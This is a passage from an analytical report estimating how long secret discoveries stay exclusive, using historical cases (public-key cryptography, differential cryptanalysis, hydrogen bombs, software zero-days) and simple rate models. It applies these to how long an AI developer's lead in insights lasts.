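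Citations also can't reveal a race in which the winner took nearly all the credit, or one in which the loser gave up without publishing, as Hill and Stein point out. These cases matter most to Merton's idea of forestalled multiples. Bikard built the list so that researchers could compare what happens to the same idea in different settings. It seems well suited to that, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often discoveries are made twice.

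### Patents

Until 2013, American law gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else filed first. When two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide who had invented it first. Clancy uses data that Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected on all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Over roughly the same years, inventors filed about 6.3 million applications that the office eventually granted. Even if every decision involved a true duplicate, the number of decisions equals only about 0.02% of the number of those applications.

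This figure is almost certainly far too low. An interference required both inventors to file, and an inventor who learned of a competing application would often have had no reason to file. The figure mostly measures how often disputes reached a formal ruling.

Rejected applications cover a longer period, because examiners can reject an application as not new based on a patent issued years earlier. Cotropia and Schwartz studied 1.4 million US patents issued between 1999 and 2007. Examiners relied on just over 200,000 of them, or about 14%, to reject applications filed between 2008 and 2017.

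Many of these rejections don't involve a real duplicate. An application usually makes several claims, and an applicant can often drop or narrow the one that overlaps and still get a patent. To allow for this, Clancy uses a separate set of applications studied by Frakes and Wasserman, in which examiners rejected 56% at some stage for lack of novelty and 32% never became patents. Clancy deliberately makes the unrealistic assumption that all of the failures came from lack of novelty. In that case, 57% of novelty rejections (32 divided by 56) would have prevented a patent, which reduces the 14% to about 8%.

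So at most about 8% of patents blocked a later application as a duplicate over roughly a decade. Clancy gives this number little weight, with good reason. It includes applicants who knew about the earlier patent and tried to claim something slightly different, and it leaves out inventors who found the patent in a search and stopped work.

A rule change in 2000 gives some idea of how many of the duplicates came from applicants who didn't know about the earlier work. The patent office began publishing most applications 18 months after filing, instead of keeping them private until it granted the patent. Lück and colleagues compared applications from just before and just after the change and found that earlier publication reduced later conflicting applications by 5% to 15%. Some applicants had evidently been repeating work they had no way of knowing about, but most of the conflicts arose even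 when the earlier application was public.

### From duplication to rediscovery

These counts mostly measure how often two teams found the same result at about the same time. They don't measure how long a result would go undiscovered if its first discoverer kept it secret, because publication usually ends the search. Clancy therefore infers that time from the duplication figures.

Suppose that a project takes a year, and that there is a 2% to 3% chance that someone else will publish the same result during that year. Now suppose that the researcher drops the project and tells nobody. If other people keep working on the problem at the same rate, the chance that nobody publishes the result is 97% to 98% in each year that follows. Over several years the chances multiply:

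chance of staying unfound for t years = (1 − p)^t

where p is the chance of rediscovery in any one year. Over 20 years this gives 0.98^20, or 67%, at the lower rate and 0.97^20, or 54%, at the higher one. A dropped idea would be more likely than not to stay unfound for two decades. If the typical project takes two years, the same 2% to 3% is spread over twice the time, and the range rises to between 74% and 82%.

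The answer depends heavily on the period each percentage covers. Hagstrom's figure covers whole projects, so a year or two is a reasonable guess, but the protein figure of 2.9% covers only the two to six months between deposit and release. A 2.9% chance every four months is about 8% a year, and at that rate an idea has only a 17% chance of staying undiscovered for 20 years. The table applies Clancy's formula to the counts that have a usable period.

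| Count | Share duplicated | Period covered | Yearly rate | Chance of staying unfound for 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of scientists, per project | 2.5% | 1 to 2 years (assumed) | 1.3% to 2.5% | 60% to 78% |
| Protein structures, after deposit | 2.9% | 2 to 6 months | 6% to 16% | 3% to 31% |
| Protein structures, after data collection | about 8% | about 2 years | about 4% | about 43% |
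| Patents, fatal novelty rejections | at most 8% | 10 years | at most 0.8% | at least 85% |

Rediscovery appears much faster in the protein rows than in Clancy's main estimate. But these rows may overstate the speed if several teams tend to start on a protein at the same time, for instance because a new technique has just made it solvable. A second result would then be most likely in the months around the first team's finish, and the rate would fall afterwards. The lower rate over the longer period may be a sign of this, or it may only reflect the absence of teams that gave up.

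All the yearly rates are lower than in the simple Poisson model, where 42% of discoveries are made more than once. The model covers the whole search, though, while these counts mostly stop when the first team publishes. The counts also don't refute Merton's hypothesis, which sets no time limit for the second discovery.

Clancy names two weaknesses in the inference. It assumes that the yearly rate stays constant, but the rate might rise as researchers fill in the surrounding knowledge or fall as they lose interest. It also assumes the same rate for every idea, which is probably the more serious problem.

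Suppose that one idea in ten has a 16% chance of rediscovery each year and the rest have a 1% chance, so that the average is still 2.5%. After 20 years, 74% of all the ideas would not have been rediscovered, compared with 60% if every idea had a 2.5% chance each year. But only 3% of the ideas with a 16% chance would not have been rediscovered.

### Results that look valuable in advance

If the most important ideas are the ones rediscovered faster, the averages give little reassurance to a developer with an important secret. There is fairly good evidence that more people search for important ideas.

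The best evidence again comes from proteins. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein propose a model in which the projects with the most scientific potential draw the most teams, and they test it on the protein archive. According to Clancy, they predicted each structure's citations using only what a scientist could have known before starting, such as how many earlier papers discussed the protein and whether it occurs in humans. Proteins with higher predicted citations attracted more teams. In their main data, the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

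Consistent with this, Hill and Stein found that structures in races received about 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest, and that 36% of them reached a top-ten journal, compared with 28%. Races may make proteins more prominent, but that cannot fully explain the differences, because the predicted citations use only information from before the race.

Two other sources offer weaker evidence of the same pattern. Hagstrom found that scientists with more citations were more likely to have lost a discovery to a rival, even after he allowed for how much they published. Cotropia and Schwartz found that the more valuable a patent was, judging by citations, renewals and lawsuits, the more often examiners used it to reject a later application. But examiners may know the valuable patents better, and Clancy warns against relying on this result.

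To illustrate the effect on the inference, Clancy supposes that an important result has a 10% chance of rediscovery each year. The result would then have only a 12% chance of going unfound for 20 years. Clancy didn't measure the 10%, but it doesn't look too high. Among protein projects in which a racing team reached one of the three top journals, 8.1% lost to a rival within a few months.

The model in *Race to the Bottom* also predicts that teams rush the most competitive projects and do them less well. If that holds elsewhere, the second team to find an important result may have a worse version of it for a while, and the leader would lose its advantage gradually.

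### Results whose value shows only afterwards

Clancy thinks the most fragile discoveries are those that turn out to be important but didn't seem important beforehand. Few people search for them, so if one researcher gives up, a long time may pass before anybody tries again. Examples are hard to collect because we never hear of the discoveries nobody made, and it is hard to be sure of the examples we have.

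Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity are an obvious candidate. Mendel crossed pea plants, counted the offspring, and published the ratios in 1866, but hardly anyone noticed. In 1900 three botanists, Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak, published similar results within a few months of each other. Mendel's paper had been in libraries for the 34 years in between.

Historians still argue over how much each of the three had worked out before reading Mendel, so this may not be a clear case of multiple discovery. People already knew that heredity was important, but they didn't see that counting the offspring of peas would explain it. Charles Darwin badly needed a theory of heredity and published one of his own in 1868. He had crossed two kinds of snapdragon and counted 88 descendants of one type and 37 of the other, not far from Mendel's three to one, but he didn't recognize the pattern.

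Mendel's laws also show why assuming a constant rate of rediscovery can mislead. Nobody rediscovered them for three decades, and then three people published them in a single spring. By 1900 biologists had learned much more about cells and chromosomes, and several were running the right kind of experiment. An average rate for the whole period would have been too high for most of it and much too low at the end.

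Green fluorescent protein is a better example of a result whose value nobody could have foreseen. In the early 1960s Osamu Shimomura was trying to find out what makes a certain jellyfish glow. Along with the substance he wanted, he isolated a second protein that shone green under ultraviolet light, and he mentioned it in a 1962 paper. Thirty years later Douglas Prasher published the sequence of its gene. Biologists now attach that gene to others to watch particular proteins move inside living cells, and the work led to a Nobel Prize in 2008. This use could not have motivated a search in 1962, because nobody could yet move genes from one organism to another.

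We can't conclude that the protein would have gone undiscovered without Shimomura, though. Because he published it, the lack of a second discoverer isn't evidence either way, and other laboratories were interested in how sea animals produce light. Someone studying the same jellyfish might well have noticed it within a decade or two. There is stronger evidence from the period after its value became clear. In early 1994, less than two years after Prasher's paper, two separate teams reported that other organisms would glow green if they carried the gene.

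### Which kind are AI insights?

Insights in AI seem to resemble the crowded proteins. Developers want much the same things, such as a model that costs less to train or works reliably for longer, and they can measure whether they have achieved them. Anyone who found a way to halve the cost of training would know at once that it was valuable. If the rate of repeat discovery depended only on the value of the goal, the higher rates would apply, and a developer should expect a rival to find the same idea fairly soon.

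But even when a goal is valuable, few people may try the method that reaches it. Mendel's question was important, but his method went unnoticed. There may be hundreds of plausible ways to make training cheaper, and rivals will first try the ones that look promising to them. They might not try a method for a long time if it works only at large scale and gives poor results in small experiments, if it helps only in combination with two or three other changes, or if it was first found by accident, like the jellyfish protein.

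An AI team that tries an idea can often see within days or weeks whether it works, which helps rivals. A good idea is therefore unlikely to go unrecognised for 34 years once several people have tested it, but it is uncertain how soon anyone will test it.

A developer can't easily judge from an insight alone how soon rivals will find it. A method tends to seem obvious once it has worked, but the company may also be tempted to think that nobody else is clever enough to find it. Unlike outsiders, though, the company can check its own record of who suggested the idea and when. If three groups inside the company proposed the method separately before anyone had tested it, researchers at rival companies have probably proposed it too. If one person argued for it for a year while everyone else thought it was a waste of computing power, the secret might last much longer.

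## How long did rediscovery take when the first discoverer kept quiet?

The best evidence on how long a secret lasts comes from discoveries whose first discoverers kept quiet while other people kept looking. There are few such cases, and many came to light only because someone else published the same discovery and the first discoverers then wanted credit. Secrets that nobody has rediscovered are missing from this evidence, so the known cases probably make rediscovery look faster than it is.

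### Cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key encryption removes that need. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps private a second key that unlocks it.

James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in January 1970 that public-key encryption was possible in principle, but he had no practical way to build it. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973, using the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the result is very hard. In January 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a tapped line. GCHQ kept all of this secret until December 1997, when, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, it put online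 the first of six papers its staff had written between 1970 and 1987.

Academics had made the same discoveries long before 1997. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, proposed a way to agree on a key over an open line in autumn 1974. Whitfield Diffie thought of public-key encryption in 1975, and in 1976 he and Martin Hellman published the idea along with a key exchange like Williamson's. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found the RSA method, which is essentially the same as Cocks's. The lag was about five years for the idea of public-key encryption, a little over two for the key exchange and nearly three and a half for RSA.

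These are unusually clear cases of independent rediscovery. The U.S. Department of Defense's short profile *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* describes the GCHQ work as unknown to Diffie and Hellman at the time, and Times Higher Education reports that Diffie accepts the British claim to parallel invention. Very few people outside government worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, which probably explains much of the lag.

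Once outsiders had the question, they answered it faster than GCHQ had. The agency had Ellis's question for almost four years before Cocks, a new recruit trained in number theory, heard about it from a colleague and solved it in an evening. Diffie and Hellman circulated the question in 1976, and the MIT group had an answer by the following April. Secrecy had kept the question from nearly everyone who might have answered it, so for most of the time between Cocks's solution and RSA, no outsider was looking for an answer.

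The academics also did more with the idea. GCHQ was still considering possible applications in December 1977. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Schneier says the British never thought of digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message and are now one of the main uses of public-key methods.

Differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers, stayed secret for much longer. In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher designed by IBM. Coppersmith, one of the designers, recounts in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the IBM team knew the attack by 1974. After talks with the US National Security Agency, they agreed to keep it secret, because it worked against many ciphers and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries if they had published it.

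DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds and mixes in part of the key each time. The attacker obtains the encrypted versions of two messages that differ in a known way. Both messages are mixed with the same key, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares them. The rest of the scrambling comes mainly from eight lookup tables, which are slightly uneven. In the first table, one input difference produces the same output difference for 8 of the 32 possible pairs. By chaining likely steps like this through the rounds, the attacker can predict how some pairs will come out, pick out those pairs and work back to parts of the key.

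IBM's designers allowed no table to be more uneven than 8 in 32. They also wired the tables together so that any chain passed through an average of at least 1.6 of them per round. We can see these rules in the published cipher, so the claim that IBM knew the attack doesn't depend on Coppersmith's memory alone.

The government published the design of DES in 1975, so outsiders could study a product built with the secret. Some worked out several of the design rules by reverse engineering, but none published the attack that explained them. In 1987 the Japanese telephone company NTT published a much weaker cipher called FEAL. Bert den Boer broke a version of it in 1988 by comparing related messages. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began work on differential cryptanalysis the same year, and Sean Murphy published a similar attack on FEAL in 1990. Biham and Shamir write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of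 the Data Encryption Standard* that FEAL motivated the first version of their attack, and that they learned of IBM's earlier knowledge only shortly before the book went to press.

Rediscovery took about 14 years. As with Mendel's laws, nobody else made the discovery for a long time, and then several people did at once. In this case we know what changed. Researchers had been given an easier target on which the method worked well.

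### Chain reactions and hydrogen bombs

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction, in which each nuclear reaction releases neutrons that set off more than one further reaction, in 1933. He saw its military use and kept the idea secret. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, reports that the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the same idea independently in 1934 but made little of it.

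Ord mentions nobody besides Szilard who had the idea of a chain reaction before January 1939, when news arrived that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer then each saw within about a week that a chain reaction might be possible. Szilard had planned to ask Fermi and Joliot-Curie to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him. Joliot-Curie's team published in March and April.

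Good teams with every reason to look can still miss something simple. A uranium bomb needs fast neutrons. Slow neutrons seem the obvious choice because uranium absorbs them more readily, but a bomb that used them would blow itself apart before much of the uranium had reacted. According to Ord, the American programme didn't consider fast neutrons for two years, until the British told it about the problem and the solution. The Soviets worked it out, but the Germans apparently did not. Several wartime programmes also gave up on separating uranium with centrifuges, which small teams later made to work with fairly minor changes. Ord thinks the American and Soviet teams had committed too early to one basic design.

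The hydrogen bomb is the best-known case of several countries finding the same secret design. In this two-stage design, an atomic bomb goes off first, and its radiation compresses a separate capsule of fusion fuel before the blast can scatter it. American physicists had been thinking about hydrogen bombs since 1942. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the two-stage design in early 1951, and the United States tested it in November 1952.

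Soviet physicists reached the Teller-Ulam design for the hydrogen bomb in early 1954, about three years after Teller and Ulam, and tested it in November 1955. It is hard to say how independently they found it. Klaus Fuchs had passed them American ideas from the 1940s, including, in 1948, a scheme for using radiation to compress fuel. But Fuchs was in prison before Teller and Ulam had their idea, and the Soviets had his material for about six years before they found the design. In January 1953 the American physicist John Wheeler lost a secret paper about the hydrogen bomb on an overnight train, and nobody ever found out where it went.

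Fallout is another possible source of a leak. Strongly compressed fuel produces an intense burst of neutrons, which leaves unusual heavy isotopes in the debris. Some American writers have argued that the Soviets learned about compression from these isotopes. Andrei Sakharov, one of the Soviet designers, recalled that he and a colleague collected fresh snow after the 1952 test, but that a chemist absent-mindedly poured the sample down the drain.

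The Soviets knew that a better hydrogen bomb design existed, because American explosions in 1952 and March 1954 were many times larger than their own 1953 design could achieve.

Britain decided to build a hydrogen bomb in 1954, settled on a two-stage design over the next two years and had its first real success in November 1957. It had more help than the Soviets in some respects, since British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war and Britain analysed debris from both American and Soviet tests. Britain was four to five years behind the United States, but its intensive search took only about two years.

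China's theorists started work on the hydrogen bomb around the end of 1960. Yu Min's group found the design in autumn 1965, and China tested a full-scale bomb in June 1967, 32 months after its first atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had helped with China's atomic programme until about 1960, but there is no good public evidence that it handed over a hydrogen bomb design. China found the design over 14 years after the first discovery, having spent about five years searching.

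According to people who took part in the French hydrogen bomb program, Michel Carayol proposed the right design in April 1967, but his colleagues did not take it up. That autumn a British official leaked just enough for the French to know which of their own ideas was right, and they tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1968.

The lags behind the United States range from 3 to 16 years, mainly because the countries started at different times. Once they were seriously looking, the Soviet Union, Britain and China took about two to six years, compared with about nine for the United States. The later countries all knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible, which must have helped, but they still needed years to find out how it worked.

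### Software flaws

Researchers have counted rediscoveries for one kind of secret, software flaws that let an attacker break in. A flaw with no public fix is called a zero-day, and code that takes advantage of a flaw is called an exploit. Intelligence agencies and the firms that supply them keep some of these flaws secret for as long as they can. Two studies in 2017 measured how often someone else finds them.

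For the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained records of 207 exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. They followed each flaw from the day the group found it until an outsider disclosed it. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of the stockpile in a typical year and under 1% in a typical 90-day period.

They also estimated how long the flaws stayed secret, using statistical methods that medical researchers use to study patients' survival. A quarter were public within a year and a half, half within about five years, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half. The average was 6.9 years, which implies that about 13% or 14% of the remaining secrets ended each year. The rate calculated from the quartiles was fairly steady, at about 17% a year for the first year and a half, 11% until about year five, and 14% after that.

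The same data produced yearly rediscovery rates of 5.7% and about 14%, partly because the calculations covered different flaws. The lower rate includes flaws that programmers had removed by accident when they rewrote the code, and flaws whose status the group didn't know. The higher rate comes from a survival estimate that covers only 127 exploits, all either still secret or found by outsiders. Leaving out flaws that disappeared for other reasons raises the rate, because nobody had found those flaws before they disappeared. The right rate is probably between the two.

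Even the higher estimate misses some rediscoveries, because it counts an outsider's discovery only if the flaw became public. It leaves out any other stockpiler who found the same flaw and kept quiet, as rival AI developers usually would.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, started from flaws that people had reported to the software's makers, and counted those that a second party reported as well. They studied 2,679 serious flaws and found duplicates for 12.7%:

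| Software | Flaws | Reported more than once |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 3.5% |

Soon after the first version of the paper came out, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes in a piece titled *What You See Is What You Get*. The paper had counted some Chrome duplicates as rediscoveries when they came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting a flaw twice. The revised rates for Chrome and Firefox are about three percentage points lower.

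The studies disagree most over short periods. Within three months, a second party had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws, compared with under 1% of the private group's stockpile.

One reason is that the stockpile probably contained flaws that were harder to find. Skilled people had found them and turned them into working exploits, whereas Herr and colleagues counted reports from anyone, including people using the same automated tools on the same code, often for a reward. They also cite figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward schemes, in which 16.9% of the most severe flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1% in the next tier down. Protein structures showed the opposite pattern, with important ones attracting more duplicates than ordinary ones. Many people want to find severe flaws, so the lower duplicate rate is probably because these flaws are harder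 to find.

A second reason is the timing of duplicate reports. In both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of them arrived within a month of the first report. If Chrome's rate for that month had continued all year, well over half of its flaws would have had a second discoverer, but only 10.8% did. Some of the drop is an artefact, since people stop reporting a flaw once the maker fixes it. But if some flaws are much easier to find than others, their duplicates will also come early. Reports may also cluster because public work on one part of a program attracts others to it. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL went unnoticed for more than two years, and then Google and a Finnish company found it within days of each other.

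The stockpile is the better comparison for an AI developer with a secret, because the first discoverer kept quiet. But Chrome and Android resemble the AI industry because many well-equipped people are looking for the same things at once.

Ablon and Bogart found no feature of a flaw that reliably predicted how long it would stay secret, though their sample was small. A former manager of exploit developers told them that the best sign a flaw would stay secret for a long time was that other researchers had already searched that kind of code thoroughly. That seems plausible, since anything they missed is probably hard to find. Researchers also told Ablon and Bogart that an expert can find a flaw given only a hint that it exists in a particular piece of code.

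AI systems have made hints more useful. Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents started with a rough idea of an unannounced flaw and found it before the public fix was available.

Duplicate discoveries of security flaws may also have become more common. In April, Lang (2026), who works on security at the software company Red Hat, described independent groups using language models to find the same flaw before the software's makers could announce it. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that maybe a third of the valid security flaws in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, get reported more than once. Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for the programming language Go, concluded in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that secrecy now protects much less, because attackers can ask their own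 models to find flaws.

When one of three leading AI models found a potential flaw in a November 2026 test, there was a 30% chance that at least one of the other two had found it too. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the security company Echo gave the models the same code, tools and checks. Of the 121 distinct potential flaws they found, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two and one by all three. That makes 143 separate finds, 43 of which were of flaws that another model also found. This is a lot of overlap for two rivals and a single test, although the title suggests there was almost none. The overlap may be larger in practice, since many of the people who search for flaws use the same model.

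### Divided scientific communities

Wars and political divisions have sometimes cut scientists off from each other for years, making each side's published work partly secret from the other. Clancy describes a study in which Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) found that, during the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%.

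Iaria and colleagues compared the titles of scientific papers to see whether the two sides in the First World War kept working on the same subjects. Before 1914, American papers were about as similar to the closest papers from Germany and its allies as to other American papers. During the war, the similarity between the two sides' papers fell every year. It stopped falling when journals began to arrive again, but it did not fully recover.

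The Cold War limited contact between Soviet and American mathematicians for much longer. Borjas and Doran (2012) studied the two groups, which had developed different strengths. Andrey Kolmogorov built a school of mathematicians in Moscow, and the Americans did much less work in its subjects than the size of their profession would suggest. When contact resumed, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for 20 years to a Soviet colleague and learned that the Soviets had done a lot of work on such problems. American citations to Soviet papers rose sharply.

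So two communities that can't read each other's work will fail to find many of each other's results for decades, as Clancy's low yearly rates would predict. We can't tell from these studies how many results both sides found, because similar titles don't imply the same result. Both sides did sometimes reach the same result, as Cook and Levin did in 1971.

Missing the other side's results may also have done little harm. Clancy notes that the number of papers and citations in mathematics changed little after the reunion, and doubts that the reunion had a dramatic effect on the quality of the work. A rival AI developer may likewise do well without ever finding the leader's method, by using methods the leader lacks. Leading AI companies may develop different methods in the same way now that they publish less, though ideas probably spread more between them than they did between the two sides in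 the Cold War.

### The lags compared

The table gives the time from the first discovery to each later one. For the hydrogen bomb, this is the time from the American design to each other country's design.

| Secret | First found | Found again | Lag | How clean is the case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron chain reaction | Szilard, 1933 | Landau, 1934 | About 1 year | Clean, but Landau made little use of it |
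| Public-key idea | Ellis, 1970 | Merkle, 1974; Diffie, 1975 | About 5 years | Clean |
| RSA encryption | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 3.4 years | Clean |
| Key exchange | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | Over 2 years | Clean |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974 | Biham and Shamir, from 1988 | About 14 years | Fairly clean; the cipher was public |
| Hydrogen bomb, Soviet Union | United States, 1951 | 1954 | 3 years | Existence signal, espionage, possible fallout clues |
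| Hydrogen bomb, Britain | United States, 1951 | 1955–56 | 4 to 5 years | Existence signal, fallout, wartime work at Los Alamos |
| Hydrogen bomb, China | United States, 1951 | 1965 | Over 14 years | Existence signal; other leaks unclear |
| Hydrogen bomb, France | United States, 1951 | 1967 | 16 years | Existence signal, British hint |
| Stockpiled software flaws | Private group, 2002–2016 | Outsiders | Half within about 5 years | Fairly clean; misses other secret finders |

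In the fastest cases, people were already working on the problem when something they needed became available. Three physicists realized that a chain reaction might be possible within a week of hearing that uranium could be split, and the MIT group found RSA within about a year of learning about the problem it solves. A weak cipher similarly sped up the rediscovery of differential cryptanalysis. In most of the slower cases, rivals either hadn't started or didn't know there was anything to look for.

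AI developers are already working on most of the same problems, so they are closer to the cases where rediscovery was fast. The fast-neutron bomb is the main reason not to assume that many able people will find everything quickly. The Americans had excellent physicists and knew what they wanted to build, but they worked from the wrong assumption for two years.

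## How does a rediscovery rate translate into the length of a lead?

The historical cases give lags for one secret at a time. A leading AI developer would hold many secrets, and would find new ones while its rivals caught up on the old ones. A simple model, devised for this report, can illustrate how long such a lead would last. Its numbers are round figures chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates.

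### One secret

Suppose that rivals together find a particular secret at a rate of h per year, and that the rate never changes. On any one day, the chance of rediscovery is about h/365. The secret lasts t years only if it survives every day in that time, and multiplying the daily chances gives

chance of staying exclusive for t years = e^(−ht)

average time exclusive = 1/h

With h = 2, a secret lasts six months on average. Half are gone within about four months, 14% last at least a year and 2% last at least two years.

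Unlike a probability, a rediscovery rate can be higher than 1. A rate of 2 a year means an 86% chance of rediscovery within a year. At low rates, such as the 2% to 3% a year that Clancy considered, the rate and the yearly chance are almost the same.

Economists often assume a constant rate when they model patent races. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) cites models by Loury from 1979 and by Dasgupta and Stiglitz from 1980 as the classic examples. The assumption also fits the best data on secrets fairly well. Ablon and Bogart tried three curves on their stockpile of software flaws and chose the constant-rate curve because outsiders seemed to find the flaws at a steady rate. Using their average lifetime, the formula comes within a few months of the times by which half and three quarters of the flaws were public. It is less accurate for the first quarter, giving 2.0 years when the actual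 time was 1.5.

### Several rivals

If there are n equal rivals, each searching separately at rate q, their rates add up:

h = nq

If each of four rivals would need two years on average to find a secret, then q is 0.5 and h is 2, and the first of them will find it after six months on average.

The last rival takes much longer. After the first one succeeds, three are still searching, and the next success takes 1/(3q) years on average. Then two are left, and then one. Adding up the waits gives

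average time until the last rival has it = (1/q)(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n)

For four rivals, the waits are 6, 8, 12 and 24 months, or a little over four years in total. The table shows the result for other numbers of rivals, with q still at 0.5.

| Rivals | First rival has it | Last rival has it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 24 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 36 months |
| 4 | 6 months | 50 months |
| 8 | 3 months | 65 months |

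A developer that wants to stay ahead of everyone should look at the time until the first rival succeeds. If it is worried about one particular rival that it expects to be careless, its lead over that rival averages two years, no matter how many other companies are searching.

The times in the last column are probably too long, because a method that several companies use is hard to keep secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that people can pick up some insights from a glimpse of a screen, so the last rival may well learn the method that way before discovering it independently.

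### Many secrets

Now suppose that the leader finds r insights a year, each of which stays exclusive for 1/h years on average. Once the leader has been doing this for a while, the number it holds at any time averages

exclusive insights held = r/h

If a leader finds 12 insights a year and h = 2, each insight stays exclusive for six months on average, so the leader holds about six exclusive insights at a time. In the same way, a shop that gets 12 customers an hour, each staying for half an hour, usually has about six customers in it.

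Each rival takes two years on average to find a given insight, so it lacks about 24 of the leader's insights. No rival has found six of these, and at least one other rival already has the remaining 18.

The size of the lead depends on what the insights are worth. Suppose the leader's 12 insights a year are equally valuable and together cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of three, the yearly pace that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite for language models. Six of them are then equivalent to 1.7 times the computing power. But if a rival also finds 12 insights a year and the two are equally slow to rediscover each other's, each lacks 24 of the other's insights and neither is ahead.

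How much time a lead in insights is worth depends on how quickly a developer finds new ones. Six exclusive insights are six months of work for a developer that finds 12 a year, but only about six weeks for one that finds 48. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, withdrew part of an earlier argument for this reason. The argument was that a single project could get far enough ahead to take over the world even if AI progress was fairly gradual, and it had treated a growing number of private ideas as a growing lead in time.

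If the leader stops finding new insights and h = 2, the six it holds shrink to about two after six months and to fewer than one after a year. Rivals find the last of them after about 15 months on average, much longer than the six months of work they represent.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds a similar effect in a model of a race between two countries. Each month the follower closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap in capability by learning from the leader, and it also makes progress through its own research. The follower learns less from the leader as the gap narrows, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than its original lead. In Gan's main example, a follower that starts six months behind takes 12 months to catch up. Gan took the six and 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose the 10.6% to fit them, so the example isn't evidence about how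 fast real rivals catch up. Most of the catching up in Gan's model also comes from learning from the leader, whereas the model here counts only rediscovery.

### Insights that depend on earlier ones

Some insights are out of reach until a developer has found others. If a rival has to find m insights in order, at rate q each, it needs

m/q years on average

With q = 0.5, a chain of three insights takes a single rival six years.

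With four rivals, the length of the lead depends heavily on whether they share what they find. If they publish each step, all four can start on the next one together, and the chain takes 18 months on average, or six months per step. If they keep their results to themselves, each has to find all three steps alone, and the first to finish takes 2.9 years on average. In that case, the chance that the leader still has the end of the chain to itself after a year is 94%, compared with 14% for a standalone insight. The rivals' secrecy therefore helps the leader, even though each keeps quiet for its own benefit.

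These figures assume that a rival keeps searching at the same rate after it falls behind. Economists disagree about whether it would. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) describes earlier models of multistage races, in which the follower spends less than the leader and tends to fall further behind. In Doraszelski's own model, the follower eventually works harder than the leader. One example is the publicly funded Human Genome Project, which moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after the company Celera Genomics challenged it in 1998. Frontier AI developers seem more likely to speed up than to give up, because the market is large and being second is still worth a lot.

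A chain of discoveries gives its full lead only if every step stays secret. If the first two of three steps leak, each rival needs an average of two years to finish instead of six. A rival might also reach the same result by a route that doesn't need the earlier steps.

### A mixture of easy and hard insights

So far, every insight has had the same chance of rediscovery. Suppose instead that rivals find three quarters of the leader's insights at a rate of 2.6 a year and the rest at a rate of 0.2. The average rate is still 2, but the secrets last much longer:

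| Time since the leader found it | Still exclusive, all at rate 2 | Still exclusive, mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 37% | 43% |
| 1 year | 14% | 26% |
| 2 years | 2% | 17% |
| 5 years | under 0.01% | 9% |

Rivals find half of the insights in the mixture within five months, much as before. But the average time an insight stays exclusive rises from 6 months to about 18, because the hard insights stay exclusive for five years on average.

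If the leader still finds 12 insights a year, it will eventually hold about 3.5 easy ones (9 divided by 2.6) and 15 hard ones (3 divided by 0.2). That is three times as many exclusive insights as before, with the same average rate of rediscovery. Reaching that total takes years, and a leader that started with nothing would have about eight exclusive insights after two years.

A thirteenfold difference in rates isn't extreme, since the gap in submissions between the most popular proteins and typical ones was several times larger.

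The longer a secret lasts, the more likely it is to be a hard one. In this mixture, a new insight has a 25% chance of being hard. If nobody else has found it after six months, the chance is 53%, and after a year it is 79%. A developer could use this to decide which secrets to rely on, but only if it could tell whether a rival had already found them, which is difficult when rivals keep quiet.

### When rivals think alike or change their effort

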